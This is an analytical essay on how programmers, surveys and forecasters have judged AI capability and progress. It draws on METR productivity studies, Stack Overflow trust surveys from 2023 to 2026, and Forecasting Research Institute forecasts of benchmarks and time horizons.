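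Programmers probably did become faster with AI between the two experiments, as METR believes, but they did not necessarily become better at judging how much faster. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, equivalent to spending 67% less time on each task. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

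Both answers can be right. AI might let a researcher build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but if the researcher would never have bothered to build it without AI, this large gain in speed adds little value. Neither answer is directly comparable with the experiments, which covered different people and tasks.

METR still has reasons to think some of the answers were too high. It examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work that METR could inspect, and it judged that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

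METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They use AI too, but they also know from the earlier trial how wrong other people's impressions were. That knowledge may have made their own impressions more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. If it made them more accurate, people can learn something from measured results that they may not learn from years of using AI.

Measuring individual programmers can also miss problems for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that in data from 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted in May 2026, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. A programmer who finishes a task in half the time may be right to feel faster even if extra review time cancels out the saving.

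### Why programmers' trust seemed to fall

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. The table lists each survey's answers next to an advance in AI from shortly before or around the same time.

| Survey | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Advance in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% | GPT-4 |
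| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | GPT-4o |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | Claude 4 and the general release of Claude Code |
| 2026 | Different question | 62% | Different question | Longest tasks in a METR test doubled to about three hours |

Developers' trust in AI fell by about ten points from 2024 to 2025, based on the 2024 figure in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and the 2025 figure in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). IT Brief Australia reported that the 2024 figure was one point higher than the year before. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a similar drop, from 40% "in previous years" to 29%. Distrust rose from about 30% to 46%, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

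Outdated beliefs about the models can't by themselves explain why programmers' trust in AI fell between 2024 and 2025. A programmer who still judged AI by the 2024 models would have given the same answer in both years, which could explain why trust didn't rise.

Programmers may instead have been correcting earlier over-trust. In the 2025 survey, 45% complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. This fits METR's first trial, run at about the same time, in which programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But the trust question, like the one about reliable content in the previous section, didn't specify a task or a success rate, so the answers can't show how often people expected AI to be right.

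People may also have moved on to harder tasks, as in Li's example of the two email-writing models. Among people learning to code, the share who thought AI handled complex tasks well fell from 41.5% to 33.7%, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). If AI was improving, learners may have started to count only harder tasks as complex. Stack Overflow would need to ask about the same specific tasks each year to find out.

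A change in who answered could explain even more of the fall in reported trust from 43% to 33%. In 2024, 60,907 people said whether they used AI, and 61.8% of them (about 37,600) did. The trust question got 37,302 answers, so it seems to have gone only to current users. The 2025 question may have gone to everyone, including the 21.5% who didn't use AI. If so, and if trust among users had stayed at 43% while no non-users trusted AI, the overall figure would have been 34%, almost exactly what was reported.

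The favourability figures also suggest this. In 2024, the number of people who answered the question matches the number who used AI or planned to. Unfavourable views rose from 6.4% that year to 20.4% in 2025, when 16.2% of respondents had no plans to use AI. Including those people would produce most of the rise. This evidence is circumstantial, and comparing only current users in each year's raw data would be a much better test.

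Another explanation Stack Overflow offers for the fall in trust among learners is that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option. If this means the 2024 survey had none, it is wrong, because 26.6% of all respondents that year chose "neither trust nor distrust".

The survey's audience has also changed. Our World in Data warns that respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Participation fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Programmers who now ask AI their questions have less reason to visit the site, so those who remain may be more sceptical of AI. But confidence also fell in a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries by the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Fortune reports that regular use of AI rose by 13% in 2025, while confidence in its usefulness fell by 18%.

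In 2026, trust seemed to recover dramatically. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) compares 87% who had some trust in AI with 31% the year before, but the question had changed:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
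| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% counts every answer that expresses some trust. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%. Someone who trusts AI when they can check it might have chosen either "somewhat trust" or "somewhat distrust" in 2025, so these answers can't show whether trust rose or fell.

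The new question is still more informative about mental models than the old one, because it lets people say when they trust AI. Programmers' behaviour fits their answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, and 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. This is sensible even for someone who doesn't know which tasks AI tends to get wrong, because familiar code is easier to check and a mistake in a live system does more harm.

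### Forecasts of AI progress made in 2022

Although programmers expected too much from the AI tools they had, forecasters have tended to underestimate future AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

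The forecasters estimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
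| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One unlikely result doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since events with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in 12. Four such results are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely they are related. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same general progress drives all four. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be that of the Olympiad gold alone, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The Institute also singled out these results partly because they were surprising, which makes the forecasters look worse than a random choice of questions would.

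Experts and superforecasters both probably underestimated the speed of AI progress, superforecasters by more, so knowing the field seems to have helped on the AI questions. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the existing trend. Predicting no change did well because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, but it would have worked poorly for AI benchmarks.

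### Forecasts that were too high

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

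Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly. If so, the AI experts' better scores are weaker evidence of insight than they seem.

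The clearest overestimates of AI concern its practical effects. Economists and machine-learning experts in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect by 58 and 57 percentage points, respectively. Broader economic promises are harder to score because they often lack a date or a figure. Fortune quotes one critic who calls the results "disappointing relative to the promises" made by the industry and technology journalists. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, and productivity gains may come later than the technology that causes them.

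Programmers' plans to use AI, as reported in Stack Overflow's surveys, can be compared with later adoption. In 2023, 44% of respondents used AI tools, and another 26% said they planned to do so soon. If all of them had followed through within a year, use would have reached 70% in 2024, but it reached 62%. In 2024, users and planners together made up 76% of respondents, and a year later 79% were using AI. The plans therefore overstated adoption in the first year and slightly understated it in the second, although the respondents were not the same people each year and the survey didn't define "soon".

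### How a wrong forecast relates to beliefs about the present

A forecast can be wrong because someone misjudges the present, the pace of change, or both:

forecast error = error about the present + error about the change

Suppose an AI scores 20% on a test today. A forecaster thinks it scores 10% and expects it to gain 20 points in two years, so they predict 30%. If it then scores 70%, the forecast is 40 points too low. Ten of those points come from underestimating the current score, and 30 from expecting a gain of 20 when the real gain was 50.

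Forecasters in the 2022 tournament could look up current benchmark scores, so most of their error was probably about the pace of change. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged how useful existing tools were. They called their first estimates forecasts, but they were still wrong after using the tools. Someone's record of predicting benchmarks therefore wouldn't show whether they know how useful today's AI is.

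Underestimating the pace of change does the most harm to people who stop paying attention, because their beliefs about today's AI are in effect old forecasts that nothing has corrected. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters in 2022 and then ignored all news of AI would still have thought an Olympiad gold very unlikely at the end of 2025. A superforecaster who read the news in July 2025 would have corrected that belief.

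Repeated surveys can show whether people reconsider their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities. The eighth survey, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 is the technology of a century. The average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

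The more experienced forecasters changed their minds more, perhaps because they followed the news more closely. But nobody can score these answers before 2040, so we can't yet tell whether the larger revisions were better. The Forecasting Research Institute's latest surveys, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, have similar limits because they mainly cover catastrophes, life expectancy and other outcomes that may take decades to become clear.

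Some forecasts can only ever be scored against people's opinions. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it does. According to a discussion of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Institute had to revise an earlier report because it had presented answers of this kind as ordinary probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 20% despite seeing no chance of rapid progress.

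METR's *time horizon* provides a much firmer outcome. It measures how long a software task can be, in terms of the time a human expert would need, before AI's success rate drops below a given level, here 80%. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The panel predicted the record at the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach eight hours. If each group expected steady exponential growth up to the end of 2026, its first answer implies a date for eight hours at the same pace:

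| Group | Median prediction for end of 2026 | Eight hours at that pace | Median prediction for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | Late 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | Late 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3.0 hours | End of 2027 | 2037 |

All three groups gave similar answers for the next eight months, but the public expected a far sharper slowdown after that than the other two groups did. As with the public and Anthropic's staff, people with similar views of current AI can expect very different futures.

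On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median prediction for the end of the year and was only 18 minutes from the experts'. The published record doubled that day without any change in the model's abilities, so anyone relying on METR's latest figure the day before would have underestimated the best model.
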